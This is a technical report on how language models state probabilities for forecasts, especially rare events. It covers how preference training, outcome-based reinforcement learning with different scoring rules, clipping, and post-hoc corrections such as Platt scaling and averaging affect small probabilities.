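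Alur and colleagues' tests of Platt scaling provide stronger evidence of hedging, because moving forecasts away from 50 percent made them more accurate. But the largest gains were for forecasts of 20 to 40 percent and 60 to 80 percent, not for those near zero. Superforecasters' predictions were also too moderate. They scored best when the researchers multiplied their log odds by 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system, so people can hedge almost as much without preference training. Averaging may explain part of both results. When several forecasters each know something different, the average of their forecasts is often more cautious than a single forecast based on everything they know.

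Other post-trained models have made forecasts that were too extreme. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, dynomight (2023) tested GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Events that GPT-4 gave a 20 percent chance happened 35 to 40 percent of the time, and events it gave an 80 percent chance happened 60 to 75 percent of the time. The model's lack of recent news may have contributed, but a general tendency to hedge would have made its forecasts too close to 50 percent.

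### Sharp word probabilities

Some of these findings seem to conflict because post-training can make the probabilities a model assigns to words too extreme while the probabilities it states in writing stay too moderate. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, measured word probabilities in situations where the correct probabilities are known. In one example, someone takes a marble at random from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. "Red" should have a probability of about 50 percent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent.

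With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, "purple" should have a probability of 34 percent. GPT-4-turbo gave it 1.4 percent, GPT-4o 24.5 percent and GPT-4o-mini 99.8 percent. The order of the colours and the choice of colour words also affected the results. On the marble questions and a set of similar problems, every model did worse than a rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous option.

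Lovering and colleagues also compared eight models before and after instruction tuning. When asked to pick a number at random from a short range, the base models gave their most likely number an average probability of 28 percent, and the tuned models gave theirs 66 percent. The correct average was 23 percent. The study did not separate the effects of preference training from those of other tuning.

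A model can assign sharp word probabilities without being overconfident about the world. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model that aims to be right as often as possible should always give the most likely answer. This defence is weaker here, because Lovering and colleagues told the tuned models to match the stated chances. For forecasts, sharpening would make small probabilities too small. If it doubled the log odds, for example, a probability of 1 percent would become about one in 10,000. The same model could therefore seem to dismiss rare events when an evaluator reads its word probabilities and to exaggerate them when the evaluator asks for a number.

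The probabilities that models write may also be too high for reasons unrelated to caution. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher numbers than people do to verbal expressions of probability, including negative ones. If a model first classifies an event as "very unlikely" and then converts that phrase to a number, the number may be too high even if the phrase was right. The study does not show whether preference training causes the difference between models and people.

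### Round numbers

A model that writes only round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10 percent loses distinctions among small probabilities, but it doesn't necessarily overstate them. It could round a true probability of 3 percent to 1 or 5 percent, and 0.3 percent to zero or 1 percent.

GPT-4's forecasts on Manifold questions cluster strongly at round numbers, especially 50 percent. Of the 24 sample forecasts that dynomight published, 23 were multiples of 10 percent and 11 were exactly 50 percent. None was below 30 percent, so the sample provides no evidence about clustering near zero. The confidence scores that Merdjanovska and colleagues collected also clustered, but at the upper end of the scale. No one appears to have published similar counts for forecasts below 5 percent.

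Models may have learned to round their forecasts from human writing. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people often approximate with multiples of 5 for simplicity and to signal that they don't know the exact value. One reader of dynomight's post noted that training on text teaches a model which number a person would write, and that number need not be accurate. A base model could therefore predict text perfectly and still round its forecasts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists how often each number appears in text and how the model splits numbers into tokens as other possible influences.

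Preference training may change how often models give round numbers, and the closest evidence points to fewer of them. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), researchers asked models to pick a number from a range. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models almost never did. This shows that tuning can change which numbers a model writes, but not that it makes forecasts less round. A person who finds 20 too obvious as a random number might still forecast a 20 percent chance of rain.

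### Two percentage points near zero

Suppose a model adds two percentage points to every forecast to be safe. The table shows the effect at different starting probabilities, using natural logarithms for the log odds.

| Original forecast | With 2 points added | Increase in log odds | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | 3 |
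| 0.1% | 2.1% | 3.06 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 2.01% | 5.32 | 201 |

The addition would change few decisions at 40 percent, but it makes a 0.1 percent forecast 21 times too high. In the earlier cyberattack example, a defence programme that isn't worth its cost at 0.1 percent would appear to prevent $2.3 billion in damage a year, more than four times what it costs. Yet if the original forecasts were correct, the addition worsens the expected Brier score by the same 0.0004 in every row.

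Hedging could also shrink the log odds toward zero. Turning 85 percent into 60 percent cuts the log odds from 1.73 to 0.41, less than a quarter of their original size. The same proportional cut would turn 0.1 percent into about 17 percent. Leading models don't do this to every forecast, since they gave a median probability of 0.01 percent to a global AI catastrophe within a year. With a median that low, they can't be adding a fixed two percentage points to every forecast either. The amount of hedging must vary between questions, so results from the middle of the scale cannot show how large the error is near zero.

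### Isolating the cause

Whether a preference for caution raises a model's probabilities for rare events could be tested convincingly with three copies of one supervised fine-tuned model. The first would receive ordinary preference training. The second would receive the same training without examples that contain probabilities or expressions of caution. The third would learn from pairs in which the preferred forecast is closer to a known frequency. If only the first copy then gave rare events higher probabilities, the preference for caution would be the likely cause. Starting from a base model would be less reliable because base models often fail to follow instructions about answer format.

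Researchers would need questions about events with known frequencies below 1 percent, such as a day's rainfall at a weather station exceeding a high threshold. They should ask the model for both percentages and odds, since the format alone can change an answer, and record its word probabilities separately.

Finding out whether training raises small probabilities would take far fewer questions than testing calibration, because the researchers could compare the copies' answers without waiting for outcomes. If the difference in log odds between two copies has a standard deviation of 1 across questions, the average difference over 200 independent questions would have a standard error of about 0.07. Doubling a small probability adds about 0.7 to its log odds, so an effect of that size would be easy to detect. The researchers could then use the known frequencies to check whether the change had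 made the forecasts better or worse.

Researchers could run a rougher version of this experiment now. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public models, including several from the OLMo and Tülu families, for which developers have released a version after each stage of training. But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that comparing these versions does not isolate the effect of one training objective. Comparing only the first and last versions would be worse, because researchers could credit preference training with improvements that came from supervised fine-tuning. In that paper's test of OLMo-2-7B, the number of failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, and only to 49 after DPO.

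Commercial forecasting models are even harder to interpret because they may also have learned from rewards for correct predictions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such rewards can push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent. No one appears to have published a test that isolates the effect of preference training on forecasts of events with probabilities below 1 percent.

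## Training on resolved events with scoring rules

Preference training rewards a model for forecasts that people like. Developers can instead reward it for forecasts that match what happened, using questions whose outcomes became known only after the model's training data ended. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used prediction-market questions to train a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) to forecast at least as accurately as OpenAI's o1. Later experiments suggest that this training corrects forecasts that are too high on average. For rare events, it can also make forecasts too low, because the outcomes that would raise them seldom occur.

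### How the training works

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. Their method has five steps:

1. A program freezes a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and writes a question about an event that will be settled later.
2. A separate language model with access to later articles determines what happened.
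3. The model in training receives the question and only the articles from before the cutoff. It reasons about them and gives a probability, four separate times.
4. The program scores each of the four forecasts against the outcome with the log score, then compares it with the group's average.
5. An update makes the text of the better-than-average forecasts more likely, including the reasoning, and the text of the others less likely.

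This is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Over thousands of questions, ways of reasoning that tend to lead to better scores become more common, without anyone labelling which arguments were good.

On 293 Metaculus questions, the training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50 percent, to 0.179. Calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The trained model beat an untrained Qwen3 model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped much less, so the improvement came from more than averaging out random variation.

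### What an update does to a small probability

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.1 percent in half of its forecasts and 1 percent in the other half. The table compares the two forecasts under the Brier and log scores.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of 0.1% if nothing happens | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Disadvantage of 0.1% if the event happens | 0.018 | 2.3 |
| Non-events needed to offset one event | 181 | 254 |

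On average, the more accurate forecast earns the better score. If the true probability is 1 percent, there are only 99 non-events for each event, so the forecast of 1 percent scores better. If it is 0.1 percent, there are 999 non-events for each event, and the lower forecast scores better.

Each update, however, depends on a single outcome. If the true probability is 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that none of 100 questions will include an event, and every update then favours a forecast of 0.1 percent over the correct 1 percent. Training on few events therefore pushes small probabilities down until a rare event pushes them back up.

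That correction can fail because the method only compares forecasts within a group. Suppose that, after a long run of non-events, the model forecasts 1 percent one time in 100 and 0.1 percent the rest of the time. A group of eight forecasts then has about an 8 percent chance of including a 1 percent forecast. In all other groups, the eight forecasts receive the same large penalty, so none scores better than the group average and the model learns nothing from the event.

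The choice of scoring rule also affects how much feedback a model gets about small probabilities. When an event doesn't happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 40 and 60 percent differ by 0.2, which is about 2,000 times the difference between the scores for 0.1 and 1 percent. Under the log score, the first difference is only about 45 times the second. A model trained with the Brier score on a mixture of questions therefore gets almost no direct feedback about its smallest probabilities, which change mainly as a side effect of what it learns from other questions.

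The log score gives more feedback than the Brier score, but most of it comes in rare, very large penalties, which can destabilise training. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines, March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. Training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because that score has an upper limit. If so, the log score's lack of a limit makes it harder to train with, even though it also makes the score more informative about rare events.

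### A normalisation that drives forecasts to the floor

The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores so that every question has a similar influence. Dividing by the standard deviation is reasonable for mathematics problems, where answers are right or wrong, but it undermines the incentives for forecasting.

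In the example above, half the forecasts are 0.1 percent and half are 1 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.1 percent forecast's small advantage after a non-event into +1 and its large disadvantage after an event into −1. An event then counts no more than a non-event, so training favors 0.1 percent whenever the event is less than 50 percent likely.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derived the probability toward which this version pushes a model when groups are large. For yes-or-no questions, leaving out a small constant, it is:

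target = (q/σ₁) / [q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀]

Here q is the true probability, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the scores if the event happens and if it doesn't. With the log score in this example, σ₁ is 1.15 and σ₀ is 0.0045. A true probability of 1 percent then gives a target of about 0.004 percent, or one in 25,000.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in a simulation of 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, and forecasts could range from 1 to 99 percent. With the division, forecasts fell to 1 percent in every category with a true probability below 50 percent and rose to 99 percent in every category above it. Calibration error was 0.24 with the division and 0.002 without it. The result was similar when they trained a language model to predict the outcomes of gene-editing experiments, with calibration errors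 of 0.29 and 0.04.

The division also harmed forecasts of world events. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model, with and without it. Many of their questions had several possible answers, so they used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Before this training, the model scored 0.731. When they used the log score as the reward, training without the division improved the Brier score to 0.687, while training with the division worsened it to 0.779. The share of questions on which the answer the model rated most likely was correct hardly differed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the forecasts had got worse.

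Most of the recent forecasting projects leave the division out, including *Future-as-Label* and Mantic's. Makers of commercial models seldom publish such details.

### Five scoring rules on the same model

All proper scoring rules reward forecasting the true probability, but they differ in how much they penalise particular errors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these differences matter in training. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models and whose software produced the study's questions. The other two, including Philip Tetlock, are academics.

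Researchers trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions, each with a different scoring rule, and tested them on 965 others. The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and concerned events 7 to 90 days ahead. One asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. About 27 percent of the training questions and 28.5 percent of the test questions resolved yes. Each copy made eight forecasts per question in training and five in testing.

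Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two scores from the beta family. A beta score weights each decision threshold t in proportion to:

t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1)

The researchers chose Beta(2,8) to emphasise low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to emphasise those near 50 percent. But the weight of Beta(2,8) peaks at a threshold of 12.5 percent and falls to zero at a threshold of 0 percent. The table's second column gives the share of each rule's total weight on thresholds below 1 percent, calculated from the formulas. By this measure, Beta(2,8) is less sensitive to rare events than the Brier score.

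The last column measures discrimination, the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Lower is better for the other three results.

| Training score | Weight below 1% | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 17% | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 1% | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
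| Spherical | 0.5% | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.3% | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | almost none | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No further training | | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with each of the five rules improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. For comparison, a forecaster who always said 27 percent would have scored about 0.204. The model trained with Beta(8,8) did worst on most measures and remained almost as badly calibrated as the untrained model.

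The ranking of the others is uncertain, because the main comparison used only one training run per rule, and results can vary randomly between runs. The researchers repeated only the log and Brier conditions, three times each. The average Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.165 and 0.166. Calibration error averaged 0.043 for the log score and 0.066 for the Brier score, but the worst log run (0.063) was less well calibrated than the best Brier run (0.059). These results are some evidence that the log score gives better calibration, but there is very little evidence for ranking the spherical and Beta(2,8) scores.

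After training, the models gave low probabilities much more often and their calibration improved, so the original forecasts were probably too high on average. A statistical breakdown supports this. It divides the gains into less bias (forecasts being too high or too low overall), more information and less random noise, and the reduction in bias was the largest part under all five scoring rules. Training with the log score reduced noise more than training with the Brier score, while the Brier score added more information. Both differences appeared again in the repeated runs.

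The untrained model's high forecasts don't establish that preference training causes hedging. The paper calls this model "base", but OpenAI had post-trained it before release. Any part of that process could have raised its forecasts, and so could the wording of the questions.

The results also do not show whether forecasts below 5 percent became more accurate. The calibration measure groups all forecasts from 0 to 10 percent in one bin, and the paper does not give outcome counts for narrower ranges. If a model learned to forecast 2 percent instead of 8 for events that happen 5 percent of the time, it would underestimate their probability by as much as it had overestimated it before, and its calibration error would not change.

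### Clipping

All five training runs also limited forecasts to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, a practice called clipping. Developers do this to avoid the log score's infinite penalties. With these limits, the largest penalty is 6.9.

When training clips forecasts at 0.1 percent before scoring them, every forecast between zero and 0.1 percent receives the same score for a given outcome. Training therefore cannot teach the model to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a million, and the reward does not correct forecasts that drift within that range. Many bot makers also cap submitted forecasts, which raises very low numbers before the user sees them. Clipping during training changes only the score, so the model can still output zero.

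Some versions encourage forecasts of zero. Ye and colleagues applied the floor only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05 percent. If it happens, forecasts of 0.05 percent and zero both get the maximum penalty of 6.9, because both are below the floor. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of zero gets no penalty and the forecast of 0.05 percent gets a small one. Zero therefore has the better expected score, and Ye and colleagues prove that this holds for every true probability below the floor.

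The problem extends somewhat above the floor. With a floor of one in 1,000, a forecast of zero has a lower expected penalty than the honest forecast for any event rarer than about one in 370. At a true probability of 0.2 percent, for example, the expected penalty is 0.0138 for a forecast of zero and 0.0144 for the honest forecast. This flaw affected only the comparison runs that used the log score. The main models were trained with the Brier score, which needs no floor.

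A lower floor would preserve more distinctions between small probabilities. Lowering it to one in a million would only double the largest penalty, to 13.8. But that could make training less stable, and a model would still need examples to learn what one in a million means.

### Low probabilities in other trained forecasters

None of the other papers on forecasters trained on outcomes reports calibration separately for forecasts below 5 percent. *Future-as-Label* measured calibration in ten bins and clipped forecasts at 0.1 percent. On 500 automatically written test questions, training reduced calibration error from 0.17 to 0.06. An average error of six percentage points is larger than the whole range from 0 to 5 percent. The error may be much smaller for forecasts near zero, but the published figures don't show whether it is.

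The closest test used less common events. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, also from Lightning Rod Labs, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast sharp monthly rises in an index of supply problems for 25 countries and 88 products. Such rises occurred in 14.9 percent of the 4,972 training cases and 10.4 percent of the 452 test cases.

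| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Disruptions among the 46 highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 16 |
| Always the training average | 0.095 | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 4 |
| Untrained model | 0.143 | 0.174 | 6 |

Before training, the model did much worse than someone who always gave the average rate. Its calibration error was 17.4 points. Only 10.4 percent of the events happened, so underestimates can account for at most 10.4 of those points, and at least 7 must have come from forecasts that were too high. Training removed most of this error and made the model better at identifying which disruptions were more likely.

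This is good evidence that training on outcomes corrects overestimates of fairly uncommon events. It is weaker than evidence from 452 independent cases would be, because the cases cover only four months and one shock to world trade can affect many products at once. The events were also common enough that the training set contained about 740 of them. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would have contained about five.

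Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found another way that small probabilities can disappear from a model's forecasts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model had to give an answer and the probability q that the answer was right. The reward, a version of the Brier score, was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

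With this reward alone, the trained model answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, about 40 percent of the time. If an answer has a chance c of being right, stating c as the confidence gives an average reward of c². That is 0.01 for a guess with a 10 percent chance and 0.0001 for one with a 1 percent chance. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence gives exactly zero, so the model had almost no reason to name an unlikely outcome instead.

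Chandak and colleagues solved this by adding one point for a correct answer, whatever the stated confidence. A guess with a 1 percent chance of being correct then earns about 0.01 on average, 100 times as much as before, and a model still scores best by reporting its actual estimate. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent, and accuracy improved. This change would be useful to anyone using a model to look for dangers that nobody has listed, because a model that answers "Unknown" doesn't mention the unlikely disaster.

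The final model was better calibrated than the original on the open-ended test and on several tests of factual knowledge. The researchers also added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to the training data and used the ordinary Brier score as the reward for yes-or-no questions. They then asked the model for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100 percent. By one measure, violations grew by 46 percent after training, although the model improved on the nine other consistency checks. For a rare event, even a small discrepancy can be larger than the event's probability.

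### Which form of tail compression to expect

Outcome training appears to reduce the form of tail compression in which models overestimate small probabilities. Forecasts moved down in the five-rule experiment, and most of the calibration error disappeared in the supply chain test. Both results come from one company and one model, and neither covers events with probabilities as low as 1 percent.

The same training could instead collapse small probabilities to a floor near zero. Clipping removes the reward for telling them apart, and long runs without an event push them all down. If all 7,076 training questions in the five-rule experiment had concerned one-in-1,000 events, only about seven of the events would have happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* lists the shortage of similar events among the basic difficulties of such training. No published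 experiment has shown this collapse in forecasts of rare world events, but none has included enough such events to test for it.

More forecasts of the same events would not help much. Ye and colleagues had their model forecast each training event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. This improved its forecasts, especially those made more than two weeks ahead. But if a disaster didn't happen, the correct answer is the same for every forecast date, so there were still only 1,028 independent outcomes.

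Two features of the training data could instead keep small probabilities too high. More than a quarter of the questions in the five-rule experiment resolved yes, and a model may carry that expectation over to questions about much rarer events. The second feature is errors in recorded outcomes. *Future-as-Label* treats mistakes by the model that determines outcomes as noise, but for very rare events they cause the same bias as in benchmarks, and training would reward forecasts close to the error rate.

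How well this training works for rare events depends largely on whether a model can apply a general method learned from common ones. There is some sign that it can, because in the supply chain study an automated evaluator found that the share of answers that started from a base rate rose from 9 to 50 percent after training. A model that has learned to look up how often something happens and adjust that figure cautiously might handle a one-in-1,000 event without having seen any in training. Mantic's system encourages a similar approach. The model describes when an event will next occur as a combination of scenarios, and a program uses them to calculate the probability for the period in question. Neither method has been tested separately on rare events.

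Where long records exist, as they do for extreme rainfall and hospital admissions, developers could work around the shortage of events by rewarding forecasts for closeness to a known frequency instead of to a single outcome. The model would then learn from every question, even if the event did not happen. Bereket and Leskovec point out that this method requires reliable probabilities in advance and may keep a model from improving on them. For wars and pandemics, developers would have to choose a historical curve, and the model would learn any errors in it.

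## Correcting and combining forecasts after the model has answered

Most users of a commercial model cannot retrain it, but they can adjust its answers with a formula, average several answers, or ask differently. Any of these can change a small probability by a factor of ten or more, usually with little effect on a benchmark score.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling converts a forecast p into a corrected forecast p′ by way of log odds:

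ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = a × ln[p/(1 − p)] + b

A developer either fits the multiplier a and the shift b to past forecasts and outcomes or fixes them in advance. The shift changes the odds of every forecast by the same factor. A multiplier above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, which forecasters call extremising, and a multiplier below 1 pulls them toward 50 percent. Alur and colleagues set b to zero and a to √3 (about 1.73) in their AIA Forecaster, taking the value of a from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden.

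| Model's forecast | After the √3 correction | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 8 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006% (6 in a million) | 160 |

The correction also increases the ratios between small probabilities. A forecast of 1 percent is ten times a forecast of 0.1 percent before the correction and about 55 times as large afterwards. This is the reverse of tail compression, and it helps only if the model had compressed its small probabilities by the same amount. In the cyberattack example, a forecast of 1 percent justifies the $500 million defence programme, but after the correction the programme appears to prevent only about $38 million of damage a year.

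### Two tests of the same correction

Alur and colleagues tested the correction on a set of ForecastBench questions, using the average of ten runs for each question. Correcting with √3 improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the correction to the benchmark itself, leaving out each question when correcting it, gave 0.1071. Fitting it to an older set of questions gave 0.1104, a little over half the gain from √3.

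The gains were largest for forecasts of 20 to 40 and 60 to 80 percent, partly for arithmetic reasons. When an event doesn't happen, correcting a forecast from 30 percent to 19 percent improves the Brier score on that question by 0.055, while correcting one from 1 percent to 0.035 percent improves it by 0.0001.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) later got the opposite result in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. When they applied the same multiplier to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They used 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions from ForecastBench, with each type counting for half the score. The difference is small and may be partly chance, but the score should have improved if the model had been hedging as much as the correction assumes.

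One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues corrected a single run per question instead of an average of ten. A single run contains random error, and multiplying its log odds enlarges that error. Averaging removes much of the error but tends to leave forecasts too close to 50%, which extremising can help correct. Averaging ten runs without any correction improved their score to 0.1417, a larger gain than the AIA Forecaster got from multiplying log odds by √3. Pulling each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions also improved the score slightly, to 0.1503, which suggests that random error was a bigger problem than forecasts being too close to 50%.

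Other differences could also explain the result. GPT-5.1 is newer than o3, the model behind the earlier test, and its instructions warned that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. Applying √3 to the ten-run averages would help separate these explanations. The two tests show that a multiplier that improves one system's forecasts can worsen another's, even on questions from the same benchmark.

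### Why a factor fitted in the middle says little about the tail

Neither test shows whether the correction improves forecasts below 5 percent. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark have a true probability of 1 percent, and the model forecasts 1 percent for each of them. The √3 correction would make those forecasts 29 times too low, but it would worsen the average Brier score by less than 0.00005. That is under 1 percent of the gain Alur and colleagues measured, so the overall score would still improve. The log score would be a better check, because its expected penalty for each of these errors is 0.024 nats, slightly more than for forecasting 60 percent when the true probability is 50 percent.

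The correction also has to extrapolate a long way. Forecasts between 20 and 80 percent have log odds between −1.4 and 1.4, while a forecast of 0.1 percent has log odds of −6.9. That far out, small differences in the multiplier produce very large differences in the corrected probability. On Alur and colleagues' benchmark, the best multiplier for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, which scored only modestly better than √3 (about 1.73). The two multipliers correct a forecast of 30 percent to 13 and 19 percent respectively, and a forecast of 0.1 percent to about one in 6 million and one in 160,000.

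Models may not hedge in proportion to log odds. If a model adds two percentage points to every forecast, no single multiplier can correct them all. Turning 3 percent back into 1 percent requires multiplying the log odds by 1.3, but turning 2.01 percent back into 0.01 percent requires multiplying them by 2.4. In the swimming example, the √3 correction turns o3's answer of 3 percent into 0.24 percent, less than half the 0.6 percent that o3 had calculated before hedging.

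A developer with no data on rare events could at least stop the correction from growing as forecasts fall below 20 percent. At 20 percent, the √3 correction divides the odds by about 2.8. Dividing the odds of every lower forecast by the same amount would preserve the forecasts' order and turn 1 percent into about 0.4 percent, and 0.1 percent into about 0.04 percent. This is still a guess, but a less drastic one. To do better, the developer needs outcomes for low forecasts. With 2,000 independent forecasts averaging 1 percent, about 20 of which came true, the developer could estimate the right adjustment to within a factor of about 1.5.

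### Corrections fitted by question source

A single correction assumes that a model makes the same kind of error on every subject. Murphy found that his system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket but underconfident on questions about French temperatures. He therefore gave each of the nine question sources in ForecastBench its own shift and added a penalty to keep the shifts small.

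With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correction produced no overall gain distinguishable from chance. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.7 points when the model was given market prices and 1.5 points when it wasn't. Separate shifts for each source increased these gains to 1.0 and 1.8 points. The system raises every submitted forecast to at least 2 percent, so the correction never received a lower one.

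*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined forecasts from four language models with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, using separate weights for each source. For a source with n resolved questions, the weights fitted to that source count for n/(n + 50), and weights fitted to all sources count for the rest. A source with fewer than 50 resolved questions therefore relies mainly on the weights fitted to all sources.

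After calibration, the best language model's Brier score on 4,974 questions was 25 percent worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models' estimates with those forecasts still improved on the forecasts alone by 3.35 percent (95 percent interval, 1.8 to 4.9 percent). The models made larger corrections in thinly traded markets. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved the benefit of combining the two, which is a reason to get the model's own estimate first.

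This gain is an average over all probabilities, and the method could still make forecasts of rare events worse. After 50 questions, the weights fitted to a source count for half. If each of those questions had a 1 percent chance of a yes, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them resolved yes. The weights can also be negative. With weights of 1.2 on the market and −0.2 on a model, a market price of 1 percent and a model forecast of 10 percent combine to −0.8 percent, which the method replaces with zero.

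A final step, isotonic regression, groups forecasts and replaces them with the observed frequency in each group, so that a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected probability. If no past event in the lowest group happened, every forecast in that group becomes zero, and the log penalty is infinite if such an event later happens.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling with a positive multiplier keeps forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve how well a model ranks events by likelihood. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), fitting the correction on half the cases and applying it to the other half reduced seven models' calibration error but hardly changed how well they ranked events.

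Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tried to overcome this limit with their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. It is a small language model (about 1 billion parameters) that takes the question and the larger model's forecast as input. It outputs a mixture of five beta distributions, which are curves that spread belief over probabilities from 0 to 1. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the distribution of human forecasts or market prices.

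On 1,614 later questions, the calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling. The average human forecast was far better, at 0.061. The researchers then applied the same corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, an exchange that had supplied none of the training data. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Correction | Brier score, original sites | Calibration error, original sites | Brier score, Kalshi | Calibration error, Kalshi |
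|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression helped on the original sites but made forecasts worse on Kalshi. This may be because politics dominated the original set, while more than half the Kalshi questions were about finance. The calibrator transferred better, perhaps because it could take the subject into account. Before correction, the models in this study were overconfident, the opposite of what Alur and colleagues found, so extremising would probably have made their forecasts worse.

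These tests do not show how well the calibrator handles rare events, because the calibration measure groups together all forecasts from 0 to 10 percent. The Metaculus forecasts in the training data come in 100 bins, so the calibrator cannot learn from them to distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.8 percent. About 17 percent of the test events happened, which is far above the base rate of a disaster.

The version of Platt scaling in this comparison has a further problem near zero. Dai and colleagues define it with a formula that multiplies the probability itself, not its log odds. If the fitted multiplier is 4 and the shift is −3, forecasts of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent become 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 percent. This raises small probabilities and nearly erases the relative differences among them, whereas the √3 correction lowers them and exaggerates those differences. Readers therefore need to know which formula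 a system uses when it is described as using Platt scaling.

### Averaging several forecasts

Suppose ten runs of a model produce nine forecasts of 0.1 percent and one of 10 percent. The arithmetic mean is 1.09 percent. Averaging the log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.16 percent. The break-even point in the cyberattack example, 0.45 percent, lies between these two figures, so the averaging rule alone would determine whether the government buys the programme.

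The table shows how each rule responds to one unusual answer in ten.

| Ten forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Mean log odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 0.1%, one of 10% | 1.09% | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| Nine of 0.1%, one of 50% | 5.09% | 0.20% | 0.1% |
| Nine of 1%, one of 0.0001% | 0.90% | 0.40% | 1% |

The arithmetic mean is right if the runs represent different accounts of the situation and each is equally likely to be true. If the tenth run's account, which puts the risk at 10%, has a one-in-ten chance of being true, that possibility alone adds one percentage point to the overall risk. This is a serious argument when forecasting disasters, because the one run that found an alarming report may have turned up relevant information that the others missed.

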